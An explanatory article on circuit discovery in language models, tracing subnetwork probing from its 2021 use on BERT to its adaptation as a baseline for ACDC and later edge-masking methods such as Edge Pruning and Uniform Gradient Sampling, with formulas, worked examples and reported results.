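# Subnetwork probing as a baseline for circuit discovery

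## Background: probes, circuits and the ACDC search

Subnetwork probing (SP) finds a small part of a trained neural network that can still perform a chosen task. It freezes the network's weights and learns a mask, which assigns each weight or component a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it to keep. Cao, Sanh and Rush proposed the method in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) to test what the language model BERT encodes about grammar and names.

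Two years later, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which searches automatically for a circuit, the parts of a language model behind one particular behaviour. The paper compared ACDC with two baselines drawn from existing methods. One was a modified version of SP, which came from research on probes. The other was HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning), which ranks components using gradients.

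### A transformer as a graph

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, does a task it calls indirect object identification (IOI). The model is given a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the sensible next word is "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's average probability was 49%.

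GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Roughly speaking, an attention head moves information from one word's position to another's, and an MLP transforms the information at a single position. Every component reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its own output back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer ℓ as

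h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h(0) encodes the input words. Because this is a plain sum, a head in layer 9 in effect receives a separate contribution from every component in the layers below it. That gives a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLPs (plus the input and the output), and an edge carries one node's output to a later node's input. Each head has three inputs: its query and key set where it looks, and its value sets what it copies. With those counted separately, Conmy and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges.

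### Probes and what they can learn by themselves

A probe is usually a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The model stays fixed during this training. A high score does not by itself show that the model encodes the property, because the probe may have learned the task from its own training examples.

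Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise labels. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to assign 45 part-of-speech tags. They then made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have encoded these random tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them.

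A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity: 4.5 points for the hidden-layer probe, 26.0 for the linear one. On the real task the probes are practically tied, yet the hidden-layer probe's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. (Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.)

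Linear probes miss patterns that a model encodes non-linearly, as Cao and colleagues point out. A deeper probe can find those patterns, but it can also learn the task itself. To avoid both problems, Cao and colleagues searched the model for a subnetwork that already performs most of the task, rather than training a new network on top.

Probing has another limitation for research on circuits, which studies how a model uses information. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it. Better probes don't remove this limitation, because a model could encode which name came first in a perfectly readable form and never use it to predict the next word.

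### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's nodes and edges that carries out one behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for IOI contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and works in three main steps. On the prompt above, one group of heads detects that "Mary" occurs twice. A second group uses that signal to steer attention away from both occurrences. A third group, the name mover heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

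Researchers test whether a component belongs to a circuit by replacing its output during a run and checking whether the model gets worse at the task. This is called ablation, and the result depends heavily on the replacement value.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value for the network. Later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset, so removing it can disrupt computation unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results, and they used averages over other prompts instead.

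Corrupted-input ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a matched prompt that lacks the behaviour. For IOI, a suitable prompt is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats, so there is no single right answer. Replacing the output of a head that carries the repeated name has a noticeable effect on the model's output, while replacing that of a head that only detects English sentences has little effect because it is similar on both prompts.

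The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark and its location, while using an Italian version of the sentence locates those that track the language.

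Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that a set of prompts doesn't define a correct circuit until the ablation is specified. For example, under zero ablation, an IOI circuit should include the components that make the next word a name. Under an ablation that preserves whatever the original and corrupted prompts share, those components keep working even when they are left out of the circuit, so it doesn't need to include them. This seems right, and it matters for comparing SP with ACDC because the 2021 probe sets weights to zero, while ACDC uses corrupted inputs by default.

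One can also ablate either nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of those components receives. Edge ablation can therefore separate a head's useful connections from the rest.

Neither level of detail handles redundancy well. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that do little in a normal run but take over from ablated name movers. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, where either input is enough. Ablating one input barely changes the output, which makes an important part look unimportant.

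### Measuring the damage with KL divergence

An automated search needs a single number for how far an ablated model has drifted from the original. ACDC uses the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For the full model's distribution P over next words and the circuit's distribution Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)], summed over every possible next word x.

The KL divergence between the full model's output distribution and the circuit's is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model assigns a probability of 0.50 to "John", 0.10 to "Mary" and 0.40 to all other words together, and that a circuit assigns 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. If we treat the other words as one outcome, the divergence is 0.50 ln(0.50/0.30) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.30) + 0, or about 0.146.

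For IOI, the obvious alternative to KL divergence is the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. When Conmy and colleagues ran an early version of ACDC that maximised the logit difference, it varied between 1.5 and 5.0 within a single run, and at 5.0 the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. KL divergence penalises departures from the full model's output in either direction. It also needs no list of right and wrong answers, so it works for any next-word task.

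### The ACDC search

Conmy and colleagues describe circuit research as a three-stage routine: pick a behaviour with prompts and a metric, decide which components count as nodes, then ablate piece by piece until only the circuit remains. ACDC automates the last stage. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every component's output.
2. Take the full graph as the current subgraph. Its KL divergence from the model is zero, since it is the model.
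3. Start at the output node and take the edges that lead into it one at a time. For each edge, overwrite what it carries with the stored corrupted value, run the model on the original prompts and measure the KL divergence again.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ (tau), leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Move to the next node towards the input and do the same, until no nodes remain.

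Suppose, again with invented numbers, that τ is 0.05 and the search has reached a name mover head with the current subgraph at a divergence of 0.030. ACDC tests removing the edge from an early MLP into that head, and the divergence rises to 0.034. This increase of 0.004 is below τ, so ACDC removes the edge, and 0.034 becomes the new baseline. It then tests the edge from a head that signals the repeated name. The divergence rises to 0.214, an increase of 0.180, so ACDC keeps the edge.

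ACDC compares each removal against the current subgraph rather than the full model, so small losses add up. Forty removals that each raise the divergence by 0.004 would raise it by 0.16 in total, even though each increase is far below τ. A lower τ gives a larger, more faithful circuit.

The search is also greedy, meaning that it never revisits a decision, so it keeps only one of two redundant inputs to an OR gate. When ACDC tests the first input, the second is enough to preserve the output, so ACDC removes the first edge. Removing the second edge as well would change the output, so ACDC keeps it. The order of testing therefore determines which input remains in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a toy transformer built to contain an OR gate. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC is sensitive to the order of traversal on real tasks as well.

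#### Why it is slow

ACDC needs a forward pass, a complete run of the model on the task's prompts, for every edge it tests. Each component receives an edge from everything in earlier layers, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of edges. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) expresses the total computation as a fixed amount for preparation plus a sum over all the edges examined. The tests can't simply be run in parallel, because each one starts from the subgraph that the previous decisions left.

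Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 small in 8 minutes on one A100 graphics processor when they treated each head as a single unit. Larger experiments, which split heads into their three inputs and kept more than a tenth of the edges, sometimes took several hours. *MechRL* (2026) puts the number of forward passes at several thousand to nearly twenty thousand per behaviour, and the search starts from scratch each time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that gradient-based methods, by contrast, score all edges at once with two forward passes and one backward pass. Learning a mask takes many training steps, but each step adjusts the whole mask, which is partly why SP is an interesting rival to ACDC.

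### Scoring a search with AUC

Testing whether a search finds the right circuit requires a reference circuit to treat as the correct answer, usually one that earlier researchers worked out by hand. Researchers can then score the search by counting the edges it returns that are in the reference circuit (hits) and those that are not (false alarms).

Imagine a graph of ten edges, three of them in the reference circuit. Running ACDC at three thresholds might give the following (invented) results:

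| Threshold τ | Edges kept | In the reference | Outside it | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3/3 | 1/7 |
| Very low | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3/3 | 7/7 |

The true-positive rate is the share of the three reference edges that the search kept, and the false-positive rate is the share of the seven other edges that it kept. Plotting the first rate against the second gives a curve, and the AUC is the area under it. Conmy and colleagues join the points pessimistically, in steps, so the curve stays at 2/3 until the false-positive rate reaches 1/7, then rises to 1. The area is 1/7 × 2/3 + 6/7 × 1 = 20/21, or about 0.95. Perfect recovery scores 1, and ranking the edges at random scores about 0.5.

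A high AUC is only as reliable as the reference circuit it is measured against. Conmy and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit has 1,041 edges, and they warn that hand-made circuits like this one probably include some edges that don't matter and miss others that do. AUC also averages over circuits of every size, including ones far too large to study. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, ACDC and a method called GCL had similar AUCs, but ACDC recovered more of the correct edges when only circuits no larger than the reference were compared.

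## How the 2021 probe learns a mask, and what it found in BERT

Cao and colleagues start with a trained BERT and a task such as labelling each word's part of speech. They keep the weights of BERT's encoder (the stack of transformer layers above the word embeddings) fixed and train a mask that switches some of those weights off. They also train a classification head, a small output layer that turns BERT's final activations into labels. If the remaining subnetwork scores well with only this head on top, they take it as evidence that BERT already encoded the information needed for the task.

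Learning a mask instead of new weights was an established way to reuse networks. *Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) trained masks over a fixed image classifier so that it could handle new tasks, such as telling bird species apart. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (Radiya-Dixit and Wang, 2020) and *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2020) applied similar ideas to BERT. These papers used masks to teach a network something new, whereas Cao and colleagues wanted to find what it had already learned, so they had to show that training the mask didn't teach it the task.

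### A mask that gradient descent can train

Each encoder weight φᵢ has a mask entry Zᵢ, and the masked network uses φᵢ × Zᵢ in place of φᵢ. Ideally every Zᵢ would be 0 or 1, but d entries allow 2^d masks, too many to try. Gradient descent can't search them directly either, because a value that jumps from 0 to 1 gives no useful gradient.

Mallya and colleagues got around this by storing a real number for each weight, rounding it to 0 or 1 with a threshold, and ignoring the threshold when computing gradients. This works in practice, but the gradients are biased. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) proposed a random mask instead. Its hard concrete distribution produces values between 0 and 1, often exactly 0 or 1, and gradient descent can still adjust the distribution. Cao and colleagues adopted this kind of mask.

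Each mask entry has one trainable number, θ. At every training step, the method draws a random number U, uniform between 0 and 1, and computes

S = σ( (ln[U / (1 − U)] + θ) / β )

Z = min(1, max(0, S(ζ − γ) + γ)), with γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1.

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Raising θ makes large values of S more likely. The temperature β controls how strongly S clusters near 0 and 1.

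S can get close to 0 or 1 but never reaches either, so a mask made of S values would never switch a weight off completely. The second formula therefore stretches S to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

Suppose an entry has θ = 0 and the temperature is 2/3, the value Louizos and colleagues used. If U = 0.5, then ln[U / (1 − U)] = 0, so S = 0.5 and Z = 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5. The network then uses half the weight's value. If U = 0.1, the logarithm is −2.197. Dividing by 2/3 gives −3.296, so S = 0.036. Stretching gives −0.057, and clipping makes Z = 0.

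All the randomness comes from U, so once U is drawn, Z is a deterministic function of θ, and backpropagation can compute how a small change in θ would affect the loss. In the U = 0.5 case, Z rises by about 0.45 per unit of θ. In the U = 0.1 case, a small change in θ leaves Z at 0, so the task loss provides no gradient for that entry on that step, though later draws will. Cao and colleagues draw one set of U values per step and rely on many steps to average out the noise.

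As training moves θ away from zero, the entry becomes more decisive. With β = 2/3, the probabilities are:

| θ | Z is exactly 0 | Z is in between | Z is exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

After training, the noise is no longer useful, so Louizos and colleagues drop it and compute Z from σ(θ) alone. This gives exactly 0 when θ is below about −2.4 and exactly 1 when it is above about 2.4. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the 2021 probe and also rounds every entry to 0 or 1 with a threshold.

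### The penalty on unpruned weights

Cao and colleagues add a penalty on the expected share of non-zero mask entries, because training on the task loss alone would do little to remove parts of the model that don't hurt performance.

This share has a simple formula. Z is above 0 exactly when S is above 1/12, since 1.2 × 1/12 = 0.1. In terms of the random draw, that means

ln[U / (1 − U)] > β ln(1/11) − θ.

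For a uniform U, the chance that the left-hand side exceeds any number a is σ(−a). The chance of a non-zero entry is therefore σ(θ − β ln(1/11)), where 1/11 is −γ/ζ. Averaging over all d entries gives the penalty:

R(θ) = (1/d) Σ σ(θᵢ − β ln(−γ/ζ)), summed over entries i = 1 to d.

For the entry with θ = 0 and β = 2/3, this is σ(1.60), or about 0.83. The formula is smooth in θ, so it gives every entry a gradient at every step, including entries whose current draw is 0.

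Training minimises the average task loss plus a penalty, λR(θ), where λ sets the penalty's strength. With λ = 1, the penalty adds 1 to the loss for a mask that keeps every entry and 0.5 for a mask that keeps half. Training keeps an entry if removing it would raise the task loss by more than it would lower the penalty.

Cao and colleagues kept the penalty weight λ at 0 for the first quarter of training, raised it linearly to a maximum over the next half, and held it there for the last quarter. They trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data), so the penalty began midway through the eighth epoch and reached full strength midway through the twenty-third. They report choosing this schedule to improve the search. Presumably it helps to find a mask and head that perform the task before starting to remove parts of the model.

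The 2021 paper describes training the head and the mask together by gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.00005 for the head and 0.2 for the mask. The documentation of NeuroSurgeon, a library that reimplements the method, also describes training both at the same time. Conmy and colleagues, however, write that Cao and colleagues trained the linear probe after the mask.

### The experiments on BERT

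Cao and colleagues tested the probe on bert-base-uncased, a BERT model with 12 layers and 110 million parameters. They chose three tasks:

- **Part-of-speech tagging**: label each word as a noun, verb and so on. The score is accuracy.
- **Dependency parsing**: link each word to the word it depends on and name the relation, for example "Mary" as the subject of "gave". The score is the labelled attachment score, which requires both the link and the relation to be right.
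- **Named entity recognition**: find the names of people, places and organisations. The score is F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of proposed names that are correct.

By default, each mask entry switches all 768 weights of a neuron on or off together. The competing probe is an MLP with one hidden layer, placed between the unmasked BERT and the same kind of classification head. Fine-tuning all of the model's parameters provides a reference for how high the scores can go.

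They also ran each method on reset networks, copies of BERT with re-randomised weights. One version re-randomises the encoder but keeps the trained word embeddings, and the other re-randomises both. A probe that scores well on a reset network can't be relying on what the encoder learned in training. *Break It Down* (2023), which trains masks on image and language models, explains that this control matters for masks in particular because, if the same procedure worked equally well on a random network, the subnetwork's behaviour would no longer be evidence about what the original model had learned.

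The results, with a maximum λ of 1, were:

| Task | Network | SP | MLP probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Pre-trained | 93.39 | 90.25 | 95.69 |
| | Encoder reset | 87.53 | 86.53 | 86.47 |
| | Everything reset | 71.53 | 69.16 | 84.42 |
| Dependency parsing | Pre-trained | 86.86 | 76.65 | 89.93 |
| | Encoder reset | 54.31 | 54.09 | 79.10 |
| | Everything reset | 39.84 | 42.81 | 74.48 |
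| Named entity recognition | Pre-trained | 87.94 | 84.80 | 93.68 |
| | Encoder reset | 68.09 | 69.35 | 81.80 |
| | Everything reset | 30.83 | 53.25 | 70.08 |

On the pre-trained model, SP beats the MLP probe on all three tasks, by about 3 points on tagging and named-entity recognition and by 10 on parsing. It also comes within 6 points of fine-tuning on every task, even though it only switches off some of BERT's weights and leaves the rest unchanged. This is strong evidence that SP is better than the MLP probe at finding what BERT encodes.

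### Does SP learn less by itself?

Cao and colleagues also claim that SP is less able to learn a task on its own. On the reset networks, which are the relevant test, SP scores lower than the MLP probe in three of the six comparisons and higher in the other three.

The best evidence for the claim is named entity recognition with everything reset, where SP scores 30.83 and the MLP probe scores 53.25. But on tagging, SP scores higher than the MLP probe on both reset networks, by 1.0 and 2.4 points. On parsing, SP scores 3 points lower with everything reset and 0.2 points higher with only the encoder reset. The paper reports one figure per setting and no error bars, so the small differences on tagging and parsing may be noise.

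Tagging is an awkward test case because many words nearly always have the same tag. As Cao and colleagues note, a network with a reset encoder still has its trained embeddings, which contain information about individual words. This helps explain why all three methods score around 87 on tagging with a reset encoder, but not why SP scores higher than the MLP probe when the embeddings are random too.

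When Cao and colleagues strengthened the penalty by raising the maximum λ to 25, SP's tagging scores on the reset networks fell to 86.23 and 68.65, both below the MLP probe's, while its score on the pre-trained model was still slightly higher at 90.66. The claim therefore holds in full for tagging at this setting, but the pre-trained score for named entity recognition drops from 87.94 to 72.26. For parsing, none of the four values they tried puts SP ahead on the pre-trained model and behind on both reset networks, although it misses by only a fraction of a point.

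SP does better on every task if we instead measure how far each probe's score falls when the whole network is reset. Its score falls by 22 points on tagging, 47 on parsing and 57 on names, against 21, 34 and 32 for the MLP probe. A larger fall can come from a higher score with BERT intact or a lower score after the reset. On tagging and parsing, most or all of SP's advantage comes from its higher score with BERT intact.

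Training a mask can teach a network a task even when the network's weights are random. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) trained masks over a transformer whose random weights were never updated. With half of the weights kept, the masked transformer scored 29.45 BLEU on German-to-English translation (BLEU measures overlap with reference translations), compared with 34.66 for an ordinary trained transformer.

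Shen and colleagues masked individual weights, which gives a mask far more freedom than the neuron-level version in the table above. Cao and colleagues also tried weight-level masks, but only on the pre-trained BERT, so the reset results support, at most, a claim about the neuron-level probe.

Testing a probe on a reset network may also understate how much the probe learns by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests this on GPT-2 with Hewitt and Liang's random-tag control task. An MLP probe got 69.6% of the random tags right on the trained GPT-2 and 45.7% on a randomly initialised one. The gap was much larger for a method that steers the model with a trained prefix, which got 74.5% and 7.7%. Judging by the random model alone, the prefix method would seem almost unable to learn, even though it got most of the arbitrary tags right on the trained model.

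SP also works inside the model, so it could plausibly have the same weakness. Cao and colleagues didn't run a control task, so it's hard to know how much of SP's score on the pre-trained BERT comes from memorisation.

### Accuracy for a given number of bits

Cao and colleagues also addressed the same worry by limiting how much each probe could store. They measured a probe's complexity as the number of bits needed to transmit its parameters. A mask entry takes 1 bit because it ends up either on or off. Each MLP probe parameter is a real number, and the bits it needs depend on the precision, so Cao and colleagues plotted a range from 1 bit per parameter (very generous to the MLP probe) to 32.

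To vary SP's complexity, they changed how many weights share a mask entry. They count 72 weight matrices of 768 by 768 in the encoder. One entry per matrix makes a 72-bit mask, one per neuron makes 55,296 bits, and one per weight makes about 42 million. For the MLP probe, they restricted the rank r of its hidden layer:

MLP(x) = ReLU(LayerNorm(ABᵀx)), where A and B are 768 × r matrices.

At full rank, A and B contain about 1.2 million numbers, roughly 21 times as many as the neuron-level mask has entries. At rank 1, they contain 1,536.

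SP was more accurate than the MLP probe at every level of complexity, even when each of the MLP probe's parameters was counted as 1 bit. On tagging and parsing, the MLP probe's accuracy dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits, whereas SP was still highly accurate with a 72-bit mask, which can hardly memorise the tags of thousands of words.

However, the comparison is less even than the bit counts suggest. The 72 bits don't include the classification head, which has real-valued weights and can do some learning itself. Both probes have a head, but a rank-1 MLP probe reduces BERT's 768 output values to a single number before they reach it, while a 72-entry mask can leave every matrix switched on and pass along BERT's full output.

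SP's high accuracy at 72 bits may therefore partly reflect how much a head can read from an unmasked BERT. Training the head without a mask would have separated the head's contribution from the mask's, but the 2021 experiments don't include that baseline. The result is still good evidence that the mask isn't memorising the task, but weaker evidence that coarse masks find something a simple head alone would miss.

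### Where the surviving weights are

Unlike an MLP probe on BERT's final output, a mask also shows which parts of the network the task needed. To study this, Cao and colleagues pruned as heavily as they could while keeping the score within 10% of fine-tuning, choosing the largest maximum λ for each task from 1, 5, 25 and 125. By their figures, this was 25 for tagging and parsing and 5 for named entities. They then counted the surviving attention weights in each layer.

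In the pre-trained BERT, the surviving weights clustered in particular layers, lowest for tagging, higher for parsing and highest for named entities. In the network with a reset encoder, they were spread evenly across the layers. The clustering therefore reflects something BERT learned in training, not a side effect of how the mask trains. The order matches what Tenney and colleagues found in 2019 by training classifiers on BERT's individual layers.

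*Probing via Prompting* checked the order on GPT-2 by pruning whole attention heads. With a linear classifier, similar to the head in the 2021 probe, named entities again appeared in higher layers than parts of speech. With the trained prefix, the order reversed, and parts of speech appeared highest of the five tasks tested. The model was the same in both cases, so the layers in which a task appears to sit depend partly on the method used to read out the answer. The location of a subnetwork found by SP therefore reflects both BERT and the trained head.

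## How the probe was turned into a circuit finder, and the later move to edges

The 2021 probe produces a subnetwork and a classifier that labels words, whereas ACDC finds a subgraph that reproduces the model's next-word predictions. To compare the two, Conmy and colleagues made three changes to SP.

### Three changes to the probe

First, they dropped the classifier, since ACDC doesn't use one and a mask can be trained without it. In the joint training described in the 2021 paper, the classifier influences which mask entries survive, so dropping it also changes the search.

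Removing the classifier also means that a subnetwork can score well only if it drives the model's own output. Adapted SP therefore looks for information the model uses, not just information it encodes.

Second, Conmy and colleagues changed the loss so that subnetwork probing and ACDC had the same objective. Cao and colleagues had trained the mask to give the correct label a high probability. The new loss was the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, or whichever task metric ACDC was using in the same experiment.

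The two losses can rank subnetworks differently. Suppose the full model gives "John" and "Mary" a probability of 0.5 each, and a subnetwork gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If "John" is correct, the subnetwork lowers the label loss from 0.69 to 0.11, but its KL divergence from the model is 0.51. The new loss favours subnetworks that behave like the model, including where the model is unsure or wrong.

Third, they applied the mask to activations instead of weights. If z is a component's mask value, the network uses

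z × (clean activation) + (1 − z) × (corrupted activation).

For example, if an activation is 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, a mask value of 0.25 gives 0.875. Replacing with zero instead would give 0.5, roughly the same as scaling the component's weights by 0.25. Conmy and colleagues note that zeros are useful for pruning because they reduce the computation needed to run a network, but are less common in interpretability research. Their version of SP can use either zeros or corrupted activations.

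The formula also shows how training finds components that matter for the task. Its slope with respect to z is the clean activation minus the corrupted one. If a component's output is the same on both prompts, changing z doesn't affect the task loss, so the sparsity penalty pushes z towards 0.

Adapted SP keeps the hard concrete sampling and the penalty, but uses a constant learning rate instead of Cao and colleagues' schedule. After training, it rounds every mask value to 0 or 1. Each training run uses one penalty weight λ and produces one circuit, so tracing a curve takes many runs. In one experiment on a two-layer transformer, Conmy and colleagues used 32 values of λ, from 0.01 to 250.

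λ plays a similar role to ACDC's threshold τ. Suppose a mask has 50 entries and the penalty is λ times the share that are non-zero, as in the 2021 paper. With λ = 1, switching off one entry lowers the penalty by 0.02, so it pays to keep a component only if removing it would raise the KL divergence by more than that. Unlike ACDC, SP can reverse such a choice later in training.

### What node masks can't represent

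Adapted SP has one mask value per node, but the comparison with ACDC scores edges. Conmy and colleagues therefore count every edge between two kept nodes as part of SP's circuit.

Imagine three components, A, B and C, in successive layers. The graph has three edges: A→B, B→C and A→C. Suppose the behaviour depends only on the path from A through B to C, so the correct circuit is A→B and B→C. A node mask offers these options:

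| Nodes kept | Edges counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A→B, B→C, A→C | Works, but includes an unused edge |
| A, B | A→B | Path broken |
| B, C | B→C | Path broken |
| A, C | A→C | Path broken |

None of these is the correct circuit. The behaviour needs both A and C, but removing the edge A→C would mean removing one of them. ACDC can test that edge separately and remove it.

The problem gets worse as the circuit gets larger. A chain of 10 nodes in successive layers needs 9 edges, but there are 45 edges between those nodes. SP could choose exactly the right nodes and still include 36 false positives.

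The extra edges also carry information when researchers test the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the effect on circuits that ACDC found for a copying task. Keeping every outgoing edge of the circuit's source nodes, instead of only the edges ACDC had selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Although these circuits didn't come from SP, the result suggests that a node-level circuit can perform well largely because of connections that nobody has shown to be necessary.

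On the toy transformer with an OR gate, SP kept only one of the two inputs, as ACDC did, and also kept several unnecessary nodes. An edge mask would probably leave out one input too, because when either input is enough, keeping both increases the penalty without improving the output. Conmy and colleagues, however, present the result as a limitation of node-based methods.

### Edge Pruning

The natural fix is to give each edge its own mask value. In an appendix, Conmy and colleagues mention "an edge-based version of Subnetwork Probing" as a possible way to avoid ACDC's slow search.

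Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, built a method of this kind. It freezes the model and learns a hard concrete mask over edges, using KL divergence as the loss. The input to component i becomes

Σ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ], summed over all earlier components j,

where yⱼ is component j's output on the original prompt (as computed in the masked model), ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and zⱼᵢ is the mask value for the edge from j to i. In the three-component example, training can now set A→C to 0 and leave the other two edges at 1.

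This flexibility takes more memory. In an ordinary transformer, every component reads from the same running total of earlier outputs. With edge masks, each component needs its own total, so Edge Pruning stores all the earlier outputs separately and combines them for each component.

Bhaskar and colleagues found that edge masks alone had trouble reaching high sparsity. They added a second mask over nodes, so that training could remove all of a node's outgoing edges at once. They also replaced the fixed penalty weight with a target for the share of edges to remove. If s is the current share and t the target, the extra loss is

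λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Training gradually raises the target t and adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to keep pushing the circuit towards it. Researchers can therefore aim for an approximate circuit size instead of sweeping over penalty weights.

They compared the method with ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy proposed in 2023. EAP estimates the effect of removing an edge by multiplying the difference between the sender's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the metric at the receiver. This is essentially the gradient for the edge's mask value before any edges are removed. EAP computes it once for all edges, whereas mask learning recomputes it as other edges are removed.

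The table shows results for GPT-2 small on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates. Each circuit leaves out about 96.6% of the edges, and the times are for one H100 graphics processor.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

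Edge Pruning's running time barely changes because Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed. On this task, it matched the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit that had over 2.65 times as many edges. Its advantage was smaller on simpler tasks, such as IOI with a single template.

This is good evidence that learning a mask can beat a greedy search over the same edges. It doesn't show how much edge masks improve on node masks, because Bhaskar and colleagues left SP out, citing its weaker results in the ACDC paper. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs, but ACDC had already done so with zero ablation.

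The method also scales to much larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges, on the task of evaluating Boolean expressions such as "(not False) and True". With written instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges was 79.25% accurate, compared with 82% for the full model. With worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25%, compared with 89.25%. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests the model handles both kinds of prompt in partly the same way. The runs used 32 H100 GPUs.

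Edge Pruning closely resembles SP applied to edges, but it wasn't developed directly from SP. Bhaskar and colleagues took their masks from Louizos and colleagues and from CoFi Pruning, a 2022 method for compressing language models. They cite the 2021 probe only as an earlier method for pruning nodes.

### Uniform Gradient Sampling

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) connect their work to SP. They note that Cao and colleagues applied hard concrete masks to weights and that Conmy and colleagues applied them to nodes. Li and Janson apply the same technique to edges, which they call HardConcrete Gradient Sampling (HCGS). In their tests, Edge Pruning's additional features gave it no advantage over the simpler HCGS.

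They also proposed a new way to sample the mask, Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS). The idea starts from what training needs to know about an edge: how the loss changes between removing it completely and keeping it completely. If L(α) is the loss when a fraction α of the edge's clean signal gets through, then

L(1) − L(0) = the average slope of L, for α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

For example, if removing an edge raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.30, the slopes average −0.20, even if the loss changes unevenly in between. A hard concrete mask also samples slopes at intermediate values, but not uniformly, so the average can be wrong.

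UGS gives each edge a trainable probability θ of belonging to the circuit. On each draw, the mask value is:

- **between 0 and 1**, drawn uniformly, with probability w = θ(1 − θ)
- **exactly 1**, with probability θ − w/2
- **exactly 0**, with probability 1 − θ − w/2.

Only the intermediate draws supply slopes for the edge's own update. An undecided edge, with θ = 0.5, takes an intermediate value on 25% of draws, and an edge with θ = 0.9 does so on 9%. An undecided hard concrete entry with a temperature of 2/3 does so on 66%. Keeping these draws rare matters because the formula above treats one edge at a time, with the others fully on or off, so the estimate becomes less accurate as more edges are partly on together.

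Nearly all UGS probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, whereas many HCGS entries still had intermediate values after 10,000 batches. UGS found more faithful circuits than ACDC, EAP and HCGS at every size Li and Janson compared, on both IOI and a year-comparison task. One of its IOI circuits had 385 edges and a KL divergence of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many edges. Training UGS took one to two hours on an A100, similar to ACDC's runtime.

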